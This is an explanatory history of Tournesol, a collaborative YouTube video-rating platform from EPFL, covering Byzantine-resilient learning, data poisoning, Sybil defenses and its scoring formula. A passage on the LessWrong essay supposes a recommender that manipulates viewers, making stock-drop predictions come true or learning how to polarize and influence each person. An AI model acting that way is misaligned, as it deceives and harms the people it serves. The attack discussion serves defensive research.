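# The founding and history of Tournesol, a collaborative platform for recommending YouTube videos

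## How the idea arose among researchers at EPFL, up to 2020

Tournesol is an open-source website and browser extension on which volunteers compare YouTube videos two at a time. An algorithm turns their comparisons into public scores, which the site uses to recommend videos. The project grew out of discussions among researchers at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, and opened to the public in early 2021.

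A recommendation algorithm is software that chooses which items, such as videos, a platform shows to each user. On YouTube, it selects the videos on the home page, the suggestions for what to watch next and the search results. Vendrov and Nixon point out in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* that the most popular recommendation algorithms optimize for quantities that are easy to measure, such as clicks and time spent. Aligning an algorithm means making it optimize for what people would want on reflection, rather than for a convenient substitute such as watch time. YouTube can count the minutes a viewer spends on a video about vaccines, but it has no comparable way to measure whether the video is true.

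The third idea behind Tournesol, Byzantine resilience, comes from computer engineering. A system is Byzantine resilient if a minority of faulty or malicious participants cannot push its output arbitrarily far. El Mahdi El Mhamdi, then a doctoral researcher at EPFL, explained the name with a story in the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *The Byzantine Generals’ Problem, Poisoning, and Distributed Machine Learning* (2019). Three generals besieging a city must agree whether to attack or retreat. One of them is a traitor, who tells one colleague that he will attack and the other that he will retreat, so that one honest general attacks alone. A "Byzantine" participant may do anything, including telling different lies to different participants and colluding with other liars. Engineers who plan for that case do not need to know whether a strange message comes from a bug or an enemy.

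### Learning from data that may be corrupt

El Mhamdi's own research applied this worst case to machine learning. Large models are trained on many machines at once. Each machine, or worker, uses its share of the data to compute a gradient, a list of numbers that indicates how to adjust the model to reduce its errors. A central server averages the gradients and applies the result. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (March 2017), Blanchard, El Mhamdi and two other EPFL researchers studied what happens when some workers send arbitrary numbers. The conference version, *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), lists software bugs, biased local data and deliberate attacks among the possible causes.

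One malicious source can distort an average far more than a median. If five sources report the values 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, both the average and the median, the value in the middle of the ranking, are 6. If the last source maliciously reports 8,000 instead, the average jumps to about 1,604, while the median is still 6. If it reports minus 8,000, the median drops to 5, which is still a value that an honest source sent. The malicious source can also choose the exact average. To make it 100, it reports 478, which brings the total to 500. Blanchard and colleagues proved more generally that whenever the server combines the reports by a weighted sum with no zero weights, one worker who knows the other reports can force any result. The median fails when three of the five sources are malicious, because they can then set it to any value.

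The median does not carry over directly to gradients, because they are long lists of numbers with no obvious ranking. Two colluding workers can defeat a rule that chooses the gradient closest to all the others: one sends an enormous gradient, which shifts the center of the group, and the other sends a gradient at the new center, which the rule then selects. The four researchers proposed a rule that ignores distant gradients, and named it Krum after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine Empire. With *n* workers, of whom at most *f* are Byzantine, the server adds up each gradient's squared distances to its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbors and selects the gradient with the smallest total. Krum can still select a malicious gradient, but only if it lies close to honest ones. The proof requires the honest gradients to agree fairly well with each other and *n* to exceed 2*f* + 2, so a group of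 ten workers can tolerate three Byzantine ones.

That second requirement turned out to be the weak point. In the podcast, El Mhamdi described follow-up work on models with very many parameters, where small differences between honest workers add up. If honest gradients differ by 0.01 in each of a million coordinates, the distance between them is 10. An attacker can then shift a single coordinate by 10 and be no farther from an honest gradient than the honest gradients are from each other. The fix combined two kinds of median and required three quarters of the workers to be honest. El Mhamdi's doctoral thesis, *Robust Distributed Learning* (2020), collects this research. It presents Krum, a procedure called Bulyan that strengthens robustness in high dimensions, and Kardam, a method for workers that report at different speeds. Research on the subject continues. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles,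 Bouaziz and colleagues, including El Mhamdi, 2026) gave the first proof that MultiKrum, an extension that practitioners often prefer to Krum, is robust.

This research was not originally about YouTube. The 2017 paper's introduction names image classification, financial prediction and disease diagnosis as uses of machine learning. By January 2019, however, El Mhamdi was treating the users of a video platform as the workers. He argued that every like, comment or follow-up video generates an update to the model, and that a few hyperactive accounts can generate very large updates. He compared the effect to a billionaire walking into a room of poorly paid academics, which makes the people in the room rich on average. In his thought experiment, twenty accounts run from one house might lead a platform's model to treat an anti-vaccine video as good medical advice. He acknowledged that outsiders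 do not know how the platforms weigh behavior, and that the platforms have tools to stop anyone from creating millions of accounts overnight.

El Mhamdi raised a harder problem in the same conversation. Medians protect only against a dishonest minority, but most of the people who make and promote videos about vaccines may well be wrong. For such topics, he wanted to combine resistance to poisoned data with extra weight for experts, much as the US Food and Drug Administration approves drugs without polling the public.

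### What YouTube promotes

Lê Nguyên Hoang, a mathematician, worked at EPFL as a researcher and science communicator after a doctorate at Polytechnique Montréal and a postdoctoral position at MIT. He also runs Science4All, a French-language YouTube channel that had more than 200,000 subscribers when the SICT Doctoral School announced a talk by him on Tournesol. Running the channel, he would have seen daily how much a video's reach depends on YouTube's algorithm.

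Hoang first treated the subject systematically in *A Roadmap for End-to-End Robust Alignment* (2018), a research program that split the task of aligning an algorithm into five jobs: collecting data, inferring the state of the world from them, learning what people find desirable, designing rewards, and acting on those rewards. The version dated 26 February 2020 already contains several elements of the later platform. Hoang warns that the more influential an algorithm is, the more people will try to poison its data, and cites the EPFL work on Byzantine learning. He suggests inferring a person's preferences from choices between two options. To combine the preferences of people who disagree, he favors majority judgment, a voting method that gives each option its median score.

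The two researchers wrote a book together, *Le fabuleux chantier* ("The fabulous endeavor"), which they launched at EPFL on 28 November 2019. According to EPFL's *In a new book, IC scientists draft a roadmap for beneficial AI*, they wanted to shift attention from the robots of the future to the algorithms already in use, with YouTube as a leading example, and they called for ethical questions to be restated in computational terms. The book also reflects El Mhamdi's concern with attackers. It describes recommendation systems as open to manipulation by people who want to spread false news, and recommends distributing and decentralizing them. The pair also discussed papers on a weekly podcast, Robustly Beneficial, with a third host, Louis. One early episode covered Hoang's roadmap, and the next covered WeBuildAI, a framework for letting people participate in governing an algorithm.

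In February 2020 Hoang went further and argued, in *Short-term AI alignment as a priority cause*, that aligning existing algorithms was the most pressing cause, even for readers who worried mainly about far more capable future systems. He seems to have meant the connection between existing algorithms and those future systems literally. *Tournesol, YouTube and AI Risk*, an essay that an outside sympathizer wrote soon after the platform opened, reports his belief that YouTube's algorithm itself had a high probability of reaching general, human-level intelligence within about ten years. The essay's writer thought this less likely, and a commenter objected that YouTube was not even trying to build such intelligence. The case for Tournesol does not depend on this prediction, and Hoang's fullest statement of the case omits it.

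### The article of December 2020

*Science Communication Desperately Needs More Aligned Recommendation Algorithms* (Hoang, 2020), published in *Frontiers in Communication* on 17 December, begins with the scale of YouTube and its recommendations. YouTube claimed two billion users who watched half an hour a day on average, and one of its executives had said that 70% of views came from the algorithm's recommendations. Hoang infers that if the algorithm recommended good science videos twice as often, their reach would grow by about 70%, ignoring knock-on effects that could raise or lower that figure. This estimate is rough because the 70% is a company figure for all of YouTube, and the share may differ for science videos.

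The next step in the argument is that good videos already exist but too few people see them. On 14 March 2020, 39 French science YouTubers, including Hoang, released a joint video urging people to keep their distance from each other. It drew half a million views. Hoang estimated that it might have saved around ten lives, and that ten million views might have saved hundreds. He tells readers to take these numbers with "a huge grain of salt", and they rest on bold assumptions, such as that the video persuaded half of its imprudent viewers to be careful. But the argument about distribution doesn't depend on these estimates, because the volunteers who made the video had no way to get it to the whole country.

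YouTube said it had removed 200,000 videos of medical misinformation. Removal invites charges of censorship and may harden the beliefs it targets, so Hoang thinks it may be better to recommend doubtful material less, as Facebook reported doing. Neither approach solves the problem of what he calls mute news, important information that goes unnoticed among large amounts of trivia. Someone still has to identify the best videos and promote them.

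Promoting quality is difficult because it conflicts with the companies' wish to keep users watching, and because nobody has a reliable way to identify quality at scale. The second problem makes the first worse, since it is hard to campaign for a solution that does not exist. Even science communicators disagree about what counts as quality, and Hoang concludes that some form of voting is probably unavoidable.

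The article then introduces Tournesol by name, as a platform that accepts as an expert anyone with a certified email address from a trusted institution, such as a university, health agency or non-governmental organization. Each expert picks any two videos and judges which is more reliable, more pedagogical, more important, more engaging and less likely to backfire. Software infers scores from these judgments and combines the scores of different experts with "a median-like operator". People searching for videos set how much each quality matters to them. According to a footnote, the platform was still under development. The reliance on experts resembles El Mhamdi's 2019 proposal for vaccines, though Hoang credits the overall scheme to two earlier designs for collaborative ethics, one of them WeBuildAI.

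### Why a database had to come first

The December article justifies Tournesol mainly on the grounds that there was no way to identify good videos, and says little about poisoned data. *Tournesol* (Hoang, Faucon and colleagues, 2021, with El Mhamdi last of sixteen authors) gives the full security argument a few months later. The project's founding claim, it states, is that "any algorithm trained on uncontrolled data must not be trusted". The argument combines the two lines of work. Recommendation algorithms learn from what users do and upload, so whoever controls enough of that material controls the algorithm. Byzantine-resilient methods help when a minority of sources are bad, but no method can help when a majority are. Safety therefore has to start with the data. The researchers knew of no large and secure collection of human ethical judgments, so they set out to build one.

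Taken literally, the claim goes beyond the mathematics, because Krum is designed to learn from sources that nobody controls, provided most of them are honest. The theorems support only the narrower claim that nobody can offer a guarantee without a limit on the share of malicious sources. Plausibly, nobody can set such a limit for open social media. Hoang and colleagues note that Facebook had to remove six billion fake accounts in a single year, which is hard to reconcile with El Mhamdi's confidence in 2019 that fake accounts were a negligible fraction of the total.

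The paper describes even a perfectly secure database as only a first step. Security establishes that a judgment came from a real person who meant it, but that person can still be mistaken, and so can most participants, as in the vaccine problem. Data collection is also only one of the five jobs in Hoang's roadmap. An algorithm with sound data will still optimize for the wrong goal if its reward is badly designed.

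The 2020 article says that social pressure, "and probably regulation", will be needed to make YouTube use the scores, but it offers no plan for obtaining either. Hoang had already argued in his roadmap that a safety measure is useful only if the most powerful algorithms adopt it, and that they will not adopt one that reduces their performance too much. In an interview with VentureBeat, he still called persuading the large companies "a huge challenge", to be faced once Tournesol had proved itself. Until then, the platform could serve its own visitors without anyone's permission, which would be useful but would fall far short of changing what two billion people see.

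### Dating the beginnings

In the same interview, Hoang described Tournesol as the result of five years of discussions with EPFL colleagues about the safety and ethics of large-scale algorithms. He said that he and a few friends then spent a year developing the platform in their spare time, before creating a non-profit association in April 2021. The interview dates from about March 2022, judging by an accompanying screenshot of the site.

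Hoang gave no starting dates, so any dates must be inferred. Counting five years back from the opening in early 2021, the discussions began in about 2016, or around 2015 if the year of programming was in addition to those five years. Counting back from the interview instead gives 2017, the year of the Krum paper. The year of spare-time programming is easier to date. It would have started in the first months of 2020, shortly after the book came out. The December article is consistent with that. The journal received it on 24 August 2020 and accepted it on 19 November, so Tournesol had a name and a design by November at the latest, and perhaps by August.

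## The public opening and the creation of the association, January to April 2021

The Tournesol site opened to contributors in January 2021. *Tournesol, YouTube and AI Risk*, an essay by an outside sympathizer with the username adamShimi, reports that the researchers had launched the website "last month". The essay is dated 12 February 2021 on LessWrong (2021), a discussion forum that many AI safety researchers read. "Last month" could mean December if adamShimi drafted the sentence well before posting it, but January is more likely because Hoang gave feedback on the essay and could have corrected the date.

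By February the project also had a white paper, a wiki and an introductory video on its front page. A reader who commented on the essay counted five sliders in the white paper's picture of the rating page, the same number as the qualities in Hoang's December 2020 article. Academics could already sign in with their institutional email addresses, as planned in that article. The team hoped to collect enough comparisons by the end of the year to make the database usable.

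Tournesol most urgently needed programmers. The essay asked for people who knew React, a library for building the pages that visitors see, and Django, a framework for building a site's server software. They would work on the website and an Android app, which Hoang considered the most important step toward reaching a large audience. The essay also invited alignment researchers to criticize the proposal and work on the open theoretical problems in the white paper.

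### The case made to AI safety researchers

adamShimi spent most of the essay explaining why people who worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level ability across the board, should care about a site for rating videos. One argument applies only if YouTube's algorithm might itself become an AGI, as Hoang expected it to within about ten years. adamShimi was at first dismissive of that idea, but came to think it worth discussing. Better recommendations earn YouTube more money, so the company has a reason to keep improving the model. The model has access to everything on the site, where users upload 500 hours of video every minute. YouTube's parent company, Google, can also afford very large models and the researchers to build them.

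These points establish a motive and the means, but they do not show whether a model trained to choose videos would ever become generally intelligent. So adamShimi concludes only that, if this is feasible, there is a risk that it will happen.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, where he writes as len.hoang.lnh, Hoang appealed to the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system's intelligence and its goal are independent. The standard illustration is a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Hoang argued that anyone who accepts the thesis cannot dismiss YouTube's algorithm on the grounds that suggesting videos is a simple task. He thought that recommendation algorithms were the most sophisticated maximizers in existence, and that companies had invested far more money and computing power in them than in GPT-3, the large language model OpenAI released in 2020. He added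 that nobody can watch more than a tiny fraction of what the algorithm learns from, so people who are sure it is unintelligent may be overconfident.

The orthogonality thesis is weaker support than this suggests. It answers one objection to the idea that a video recommender could become an AGI, but it doesn't give a reason to think that one will. In the same comment, Hoang also argues, without relying on AGI, that recommendation algorithms direct the attention of billions of people, and that directing it toward political scandals during a deadly pandemic makes the pandemic harder to fight.

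adamShimi argued that a very intelligent recommender could do harm even though powerful people do not ask YouTube what to do, and compared it to the Predict-O-Matic, an imaginary machine from an earlier forum post that answers questions about the future. Such a machine may acquire an incentive to make predictions that come true because people believe them. YouTube's algorithm could do something similar by showing many people a video that predicts a fall in a company's stock. Viewers would sell, the price would fall, and the recommendation would look accurate. A single recommendation has little influence on any one viewer, but YouTube's audience is large enough to make up for that.

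One commenter doubted that YouTube's algorithm has this incentive. Developers often train a model by scoring its predictions against past data, which the model can't change, so influencing the outcome would not improve its score. The commenter thought the algorithm could learn to recommend polarizing videos simply because they lead individual viewers to watch more, but that learning that a polarized society watches more YouTube would take a different kind of reasoning.

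adamShimi conceded the point about past data and said that the problem belongs more to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the consequences of its own actions. Researchers had already tried a recommender of that kind on YouTube, though outsiders could not tell whether the main algorithm worked that way. On polarization, adamShimi replied that the algorithm could do harm without any insight into society. It might learn which video polarizes which viewer, and build ever better models of how to influence people.

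Another commenter objected that an AGI would cost too much to run. GPT-3 cost about 6 cents per 1,000 tokens, the word fragments a language model processes. An AGI might well cost 6 cents per token, while a YouTube creator earned perhaps 1 to 3 cents per ad view. adamShimi pointed out that the relevant figure was YouTube's revenue, not the creators', and did not feel able to judge the argument without more information.

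The commenter redid the calculation without the creators' earnings. If the cost of computing was already within a factor of ten of the revenue it produced, a model 100 times as large would need roughly 30 times the revenue to pay for itself. The commenter argued that advertisements would have to become so appealing that people visited YouTube just to see them. After writing this out, the commenter became less sure, because GPT-3 was about 100 times as large as its predecessor and much better. adamShimi suggested that revenue might rise more smoothly if advertisers paid by the view, since better recommendations keep people watching. The commenter replied that advertisers pay for views only because views lead to purchases. The exchange ended without either of them knowing YouTube's actual costs.

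The same commenter also objected that YouTube was not trying to build an AGI, and that some other rich company that was trying would get there first. adamShimi agreed, adding that YouTube also had less reason to do private research on the subject. This objection has held up better than the commenter's other one, because the most capable general systems have since come from companies that set out to build them, not from a video recommender.

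A third question was what the algorithm can do, since it cannot redesign itself and can only recommend videos that already exist. adamShimi thought the GPT models were evidence that an AGI might not need to improve itself. adamShimi had initially considered the restriction to existing videos a massive limitation, but softened this view after Hoang argued in conversation that YouTube has so many videos that it probably already has something close to any broad request, such as a video of someone arguing against the philosopher Thomas Kuhn. A commenter replied that, for AI to advance explosively, human researchers would probably have to use the recommendations to design a more general system, and was unsure how many videos would help them.

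adamShimi's other argument does not depend on any of this. Value learning is the attempt to have a machine infer what people value from what they say and do. Researchers in the field could use Tournesol's database as a benchmark for comparing their methods. They could also train a model on it and then examine the model to find out how experts recognize a worthwhile video. Because any real database contains mistakes and attacks, it would help theorists choose realistic assumptions. Hoang had made a related point on the Effective Altruism Forum, where he called recommendation algorithms a "perfect practice playground" for alignment. People have to specify the right goal for them without an AGI's help, and then persuade the companies to adopt it.

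This is the stronger of the two arguments, but it depended on a database that the project had only just begun to collect. Most commenters didn't discuss it. One reader, however, worried about bad ratings and gave the example of a seller on the shopping site AliExpress who receives one star from a customer still waiting for the parcel. The reader proposed a button for disputing another person's rating, and more weight for contributors who explain theirs. The Tournesol team replied that the current algorithms were "by no means a final solution" and that the data should encourage research on better ones. Contributors could already rate their confidence in a judgment from zero to three stars, and the site might require a written comment from anyone who chose three.

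The essay drew a modest response on LessWrong, with 36 points and 13 comments, while several other posts from the same week passed 100 points. Hoang kept addressing this audience. *Google's ethics is alarming*, apparently by him and posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 25 February 2021, warned that competition between AI companies was rewarding performance over safety, and referred readers to the Tournesol wiki that he and his colleagues maintained.

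### From a website to an organization

Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists 23 March 2021 as the creation date of Tournesol's present code repository on GitHub, the service where the developers store and share their work. Some of the code must be older than the repository, because the site had been running since January. The repository may have been private at first, but it was public by the time of the 2021 paper, which links to the project's GitHub page and includes statistics from 27 May.

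Firefox Stats' *Tournesol Extension* dates the creation of the Firefox browser extension to 27 April 2021. The extension displays Tournesol's recommendations on YouTube. This date, too, is weak evidence of when the programming began, and it applies only to Firefox. The paper also mentions a Chrome version, which may have come earlier or later.

Hoang told VentureBeat that the association was created the same month. He was speaking about a year later and did not give a day, so the association may have come shortly before or after the Firefox extension.

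VentureBeat's reporter called the organization the Tournesol Foundation, but in Switzerland a foundation is a different legal form from an association. A Swiss association consists of members who govern it, and a non-commercial one acquires legal personality through its written statutes, usually without an entry in the commercial register. A foundation is a body of assets that a founder commits to a purpose by notarial deed or will. Hoang's term, "association", is more reliable because he helped create the organization, and he and his colleagues also write "Tournesol Association" in the 2021 paper. They give its location only as "Switzerland", though Lausanne is the obvious guess because EPFL is there.

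Hoang is also the only founder who can be identified with confidence. VentureBeat and the SICT Doctoral School both describe him as a cofounder without naming the others, and he himself spoke only of "a few friends". Polytechnique Insights' *Lê Nguyên Hoang*, an undated profile, gives his title as "Co-founder and President of Tournesol.app", which presumably means president of the association. He may have been president from its creation in April 2021, but the title alone does not establish this. The profile is probably later than the doctoral school's biography, because it puts his work at EPFL in the past, whereas the biography describes him as still employed there.

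### The sixteen authors

The author list of the 2021 paper is the best record of who belonged to the project in its first months. All sixteen authors except Ben Crulis, who lists only the University of Tours, give the Tournesol Association as an affiliation. Six also belonged to EPFL's computer science school: Hoang, Dalia Papuc, Orfeas Liossatos, Anastasiia Kucherenko, Felix Grimberg and Sébastien Rouault. Five others, Louis Faucon, Aidan Jungo, Sergei Volodin, Isabela Constantin and Chris Vossen, list only the association.

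The remaining four worked at universities and research institutes elsewhere. El Mhamdi had moved to École Polytechnique in France. Alexandre Maurer was at UM6P, a university in Benguerir, Morocco, and Vlad Nitu was with the French research agency CNRS at INSA Lyon, an engineering school. Mariame Tighanimine belonged to LISE, a research laboratory that CNRS runs with the Paris institution CNAM. VentureBeat described the founders as a team at EPFL. The project did begin there, but ten of the paper's sixteen authors list no post at EPFL.

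The paper does not specify each author's contribution, but its bibliography gives some idea of what a few of them brought to the project. Rouault had worked with El Mhamdi on Byzantine-resilient learning and completed an EPFL thesis on the subject in 2021. Faucon had written an article with Hoang and El Mhamdi on recommendation algorithms as a neglected opportunity for public health.

Tighanimine contributed research from 2019 on how internet platforms weakened the French media and trade unions during the yellow vest protests. The 2021 paper cites that work in support of a political argument that Hoang's earlier articles had not developed. According to this argument, journalists, teachers, public health officials and lawmakers used to decide which messages deserved a wide audience, but platforms have taken over much of this role. The older institutions lack the tools to perform that role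 online, where a platform makes billions of such decisions a minute. Tournesol was meant to give them those tools. On this view, the site recruited experts to restore some of their former influence as well as to obtain reliable data.

An author was not necessarily a founder or a programmer, and some people who wrote code are not listed as authors. Hoang and colleagues thank "many individuals" who voluntarily contributed to the code and the database. A French software developer in Lausanne, formerly a research engineer with EPFL's distributed computing group, claims on GitHub to be a member of the Tournesol team but is not among the sixteen authors. The profile is undated, so the developer may have joined after April 2021.

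In February the project had asked for volunteer programmers. A few months later, Hoang and colleagues announced in their paper that the association was looking for money to hire "top developers", who would make the site easier to use, more secure and able to handle more people. This was probably one of the practical reasons for having an association, which can accept donations and employ staff in its own name. Hoang and colleagues put equal emphasis on the need for many more contributors, from a more diverse population than the young, tech-savvy men they expected the platform to attract.

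## The first documented version of the platform, May 2021

The 2021 paper is the first detailed description of how Tournesol worked. It includes a screenshot of the site's top recommendations on 27 May 2021, and the ratings the team analyzed probably date from about the same time.

A contributor picked any two videos and moved a slider between them. At 0 the slider fully favored the left-hand video, at 100 the right-hand one, and at 50 neither. By default the page showed one slider, for the criterion "should be largely recommended". In an August 2023 account of the platform, Hoang and colleagues explain that for this criterion contributors are asked to imagine themselves as the algorithm, with room for only a few recommendations.

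Contributors could add up to nine optional criteria. Five of them matched the qualities in Hoang's December 2020 article, such as reliability and importance. The other four were layman-friendliness, diversity and inclusion, encouraging better habits, and being entertaining and relaxing. The software computed a score for each criterion, and the site ranked the videos by a sum of these scores, weighted by the visitor's priorities. The team already doubted that a sum was the right way to combine the scores, because a fairly reliable video is far better than a misleading one but not far worse than an extremely reliable one.

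Contributors could rate their confidence out of three stars. The default was two, according to a team member's comment on *Tournesol, YouTube and AI Risk*. The published scoring formula does not use these stars, but the team hoped that such extra data would later help researchers tell considered judgments from hasty ones.

### Comparisons instead of stars

Star ratings tend to pile up at the ends of the scale. *Resorting Media Ratings*, the documentation for a program that ranks items by pairwise comparison, notes that when most items have top marks, the ratings no longer separate the excellent from the mediocre. Comparing two videos avoids this, since they cannot both be better than each other. *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons* (Fageot, Farhadkhani et al., 2023) adds that students and job candidates are arguably easier to compare than to assess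 directly.

Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that comparing videos seems to take more mental effort than rating them in other ways, so contributors may give up sooner. But they expect comparisons to produce more thoughtful judgments, and they cite research suggesting that such judgments are less prejudiced against outsiders.

The site also hid other people's votes from contributors while they made a comparison, according to VentureBeat's *Researchers turn to crowdsourcing for better YouTube recommendations*. To explain why this matters, the article mentions research finding that a single extra upvote on a comment can snowball into more. It describes the site in about March 2022, so the rule may be newer than the May 2021 version.

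### Who could vote

Anyone could open an account, but only verified contributors affected the global scores. This rule guarded against Sybil attacks, in which one person gains influence by running many fake accounts. Tournesol verified contributors through their email addresses. An institution that gives addresses only to its staff or students in effect vouches that each one belongs to a real person. Hoang and colleagues name the domains of EPFL and the World Health Organization as examples that Tournesol trusted. It did not trust Gmail or Proton Mail, where one person can easily open many accounts.

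Other defenses against Sybil attacks make influence expensive, for example by requiring computing power or money. They favor the rich, and a very rich attacker can still overcome them. A system that gave each person exactly one proof of identity would be fairer, but it is notoriously hard to build on a large scale.

Hoang and colleagues call the email rule "very exclusive", because most people have no address at a trusted domain. Someone with only a Gmail address could compare videos and receive individual scores, but had no influence on what Tournesol recommended to everyone else. The team hoped to fix this by letting contributors vouch for one another. In 2021 it did not yet know how to do so safely, since an attacker with one verified account might use it to vouch for many fake ones.

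Contributors could keep their ratings private, and private ratings still counted toward the global scores. Privacy protects someone who wants to recommend a video that criticizes an employer or a government. But outsiders cannot audit private ratings, so Hoang and colleagues later described them as a vulnerability.

### From sliders to scores

For each criterion, the software computed an individual score for every contributor and video, and a global score for every video. It found all of these at once, by searching for the values that make the following total, called the loss, as small as possible:

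Loss = Σ ℓ(θₙᵥ − θₙᵤ, r) + λ Σ wₙᵥ |θₙᵥ − ρᵥ| + λν Σ ρᵥ²

Here θₙᵥ is contributor n's individual score for video v, u is the video v is compared with, and ρᵥ is the global score of v. The rating r is the slider position, rescaled so that 0 becomes −1, 50 becomes 0 and 100 becomes 1. The weight wₙᵥ increases with the number of times n has compared v with other videos. The settings λ and ν were both 1.

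The comparison term, ℓ, comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Similar ideas underlie the Elo ratings of chess players. The model uses the difference between two videos' scores to calculate the probability that a contributor will prefer one to the other. A video that scores one point higher has about a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores two points higher has about an 88% chance. The software looks for scores that would make the contributors' choices likely.

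The formula for this term is ℓ(t, r) = ln(1 + exp(tr)), where t is the score of the left-hand video minus the score of the right-hand one. Suppose a contributor favors the right-hand video by moving the slider to 100, so that r = 1. The term is then 0.69 if the two videos have equal scores, 0.31 if the right-hand video is a point ahead, and 1.31 if the left-hand video is a point ahead. Minimizing the loss thus raises the right-hand video's score relative to the other's. One sentence in the paper gives r = 1 the opposite meaning, that the first video is better. Since the formula matches the slider, the mistake is probably in that sentence.

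The team admitted that this model suited the slider badly. Bradley and Terry designed it for choices with only two outcomes. When r = 0, the term is 0.69 whatever the scores are, so a contributor's careful judgment that two videos are equally good has no effect on their scores. Slight preferences cause a related problem. A slider at 60 pushes the two scores apart more gently than a slider at 100, but the term keeps shrinking however far apart they move, so nothing in it keeps the gap small. Tournesol later adopted a model by Fageot and colleagues that handles graded comparisons.

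The absolute-value term ties individual scores to global ones. If a contributor has compared a video only once or twice, the opinions of others help to set that contributor's score for it. Each contributor also pulls the global score toward their individual score, with a strength of λ times the contributor's weight. This strength does not grow with the distance between the two scores, so a contributor with an extreme opinion pulls no harder than one whose opinion is slightly higher than the rest. When many people have rated a video, the global score settles near the median of their individual scores.

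The last term penalizes large global scores by pulling each one toward zero, more strongly the further it is from zero.

### How much one person could change

A contributor's weight w for a video is R/(C + R), where R is the number of comparisons and C was set to 3. Three comparisons therefore give a weight of 0.5, and nine give 0.75. If only one contributor has rated a video and gave it a very high individual score, that score pulls the global score ρ upward with strength λw, while the penalty pulls it back with strength 2λνρ. The two balance when ρ = w/(2ν), which is half the weight when ν = 1.

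| Comparisons of the video | Contributor's weight | Highest global score the contributor can produce alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| 27 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

However many comparisons the contributor makes, the score cannot exceed 0.5.

This limit applies even at realistic individual scores. For example, a contributor might be the only person to have rated four videos and prefer one of them to each of the other three, with the slider at the extreme each time. Minimizing the loss then gives the preferred video an individual score of about 1.53 but a global score of only 0.25. The other three each get a global score of about −0.08.

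Other people's ratings restrict an attacker further. Suppose three honest contributors, each with a weight of 0.75, have individual scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 for a video. Its global score is 0.3. If an attacker with the same weight joins with an individual score of 1,000, the global score stays at 0.3. Just above 0.3, two contributors pull the score upward and two pull it downward, so the penalty prevents any rise. An attacker who pulls downward can lower the global score to 0.2, because the penalty also pulls downward, but 0.2 is still an honest contributor's score.

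These limits apply to each account, so one person who made nine comparisons from each of ten fake accounts would raise the ceiling for an otherwise unrated video from 0.375 to 3.75. The formula could therefore protect the scores only if the email rule kept such accounts out.

The same mechanism kept the scores of rarely compared videos low, whatever their quality. With three comparisons per contributor, a video needed four enthusiastic contributors before its global score could reach 1. This caution is sensible when a site has little data, but it partly conflicts with Hoang's aim of bringing neglected information to a wide audience, because an important video that only one contributor had found would stay near the middle of the ranking. The team planned to lower ν as more people joined, which would give every contributor, including attackers, more potential influence on scores.

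### Honest voters and strategic ones

A voting system is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting an opinion. This differs from Byzantine resilience, which usually assumes that most participants are honest, whereas all voters may be tempted to exaggerate their preferences. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that when there are at least three options, dictatorship is the only deterministic voting rule that is strategyproof and respects unanimous preferences.

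Voting on a single number is an exception, because the median is strategyproof. A voter who wants a result above the median can't raise it by reporting an even higher number, as they could with an average, and reporting a number below the median can only make the result worse for them.

The Tournesol team appealed to the principle of "one voter, one vote with a unit force", from *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021). The geometric median extends the median to two or more dimensions. Each voter pulls on a point with the same force, and the result is the place where the pulls cancel. The Tournesol team thought the principle suggested "a reasonable amount of strategyproofness", but it does not guarantee any. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that, in two or more dimensions, a voter in the right position can gain by lying, with no general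 limit on the gain. They also show that such positions are very specific, so strong incentives to lie may be uncommon.

Tournesol's loss function comes from Licchavi, a learning framework that Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2021) describe in *Strategyproof Learning*. They prove that Licchavi is strategyproof if enough honest answers from a person reveal their true preferences, and if the part of the loss that depends on those answers splits into separate pieces, one for each score.

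The Tournesol team acknowledged that the theorem "does not quite apply" because the platform met neither condition. A comparison always involves two scores, so the loss does not split. Comparisons also show only the differences between scores. Raising all of a contributor's scores by one point leaves the comparison term unchanged, so no number of honest comparisons can determine the scores themselves. The gap matters because Farhadkhani and colleagues proved in a February 2022 revision that Licchavi offers no general guarantee without further conditions.

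In practice, a contributor who wanted to promote a video on Tournesol could raise its scores by exaggerating and moving the slider all the way. If the lone contributor with four videos honestly considers the winner only slightly better and sets the slider to 60 in its favor each time, the winner's individual score falls from 1.53 to about 0.15, and its global score from 0.25 to about 0.15.

Contributors could also have this effect unintentionally. The team compared two users who had rated similar videos. The user aidjango kept the slider close to the middle, while le_science4all, presumably Hoang, chose more extreme positions. The researchers expected the differences in their individual scores to reflect rating style more than real disagreement. Comparisons had removed the problem of generous and strict star ratings, but the slider reintroduced a version of it. The team proposed that the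 software learn each contributor's habits and correct for them.

### The ratings behind the first scores

In the May 2021 data, a few contributors supplied most of the ratings, and most contributors supplied very few. The loss function limited how much the most active contributors could influence any one video's score, but not how many videos they could rate. A very active contributor could therefore still decide the order of all the videos nobody else had compared.

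The team also drew a network of the videos, with a line between any two that someone had compared. It had a dense center, but many videos had few links to the rest, which makes scores hard to interpret. If nobody has compared a group of chess lectures with a group of climate documentaries, directly or through a chain of other videos, there is no way to tell from the contributors' choices whether the best lecture is better than the best documentary.

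Many videos had so few ratings that the rankings changed noticeably when the researchers varied the settings λ and ν. They noted that these settings would hardly matter if the site had many very active contributors. The site was far from that point in May 2021, so the first published rankings partly reflected the team's choice of settings.

Most of the ten criteria were only weakly correlated, so they worked fairly well as separate questions. Reliability, clarity and resilience to backfiring overlapped somewhat, as did importance and encouraging better habits. More than 50 videos were Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other video beat them on every criterion, which is easy to achieve with ten criteria. The researchers suspected that contributors mostly rated videos they already considered worth recommending. The database contained much less information about videos that an algorithm should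 avoid.

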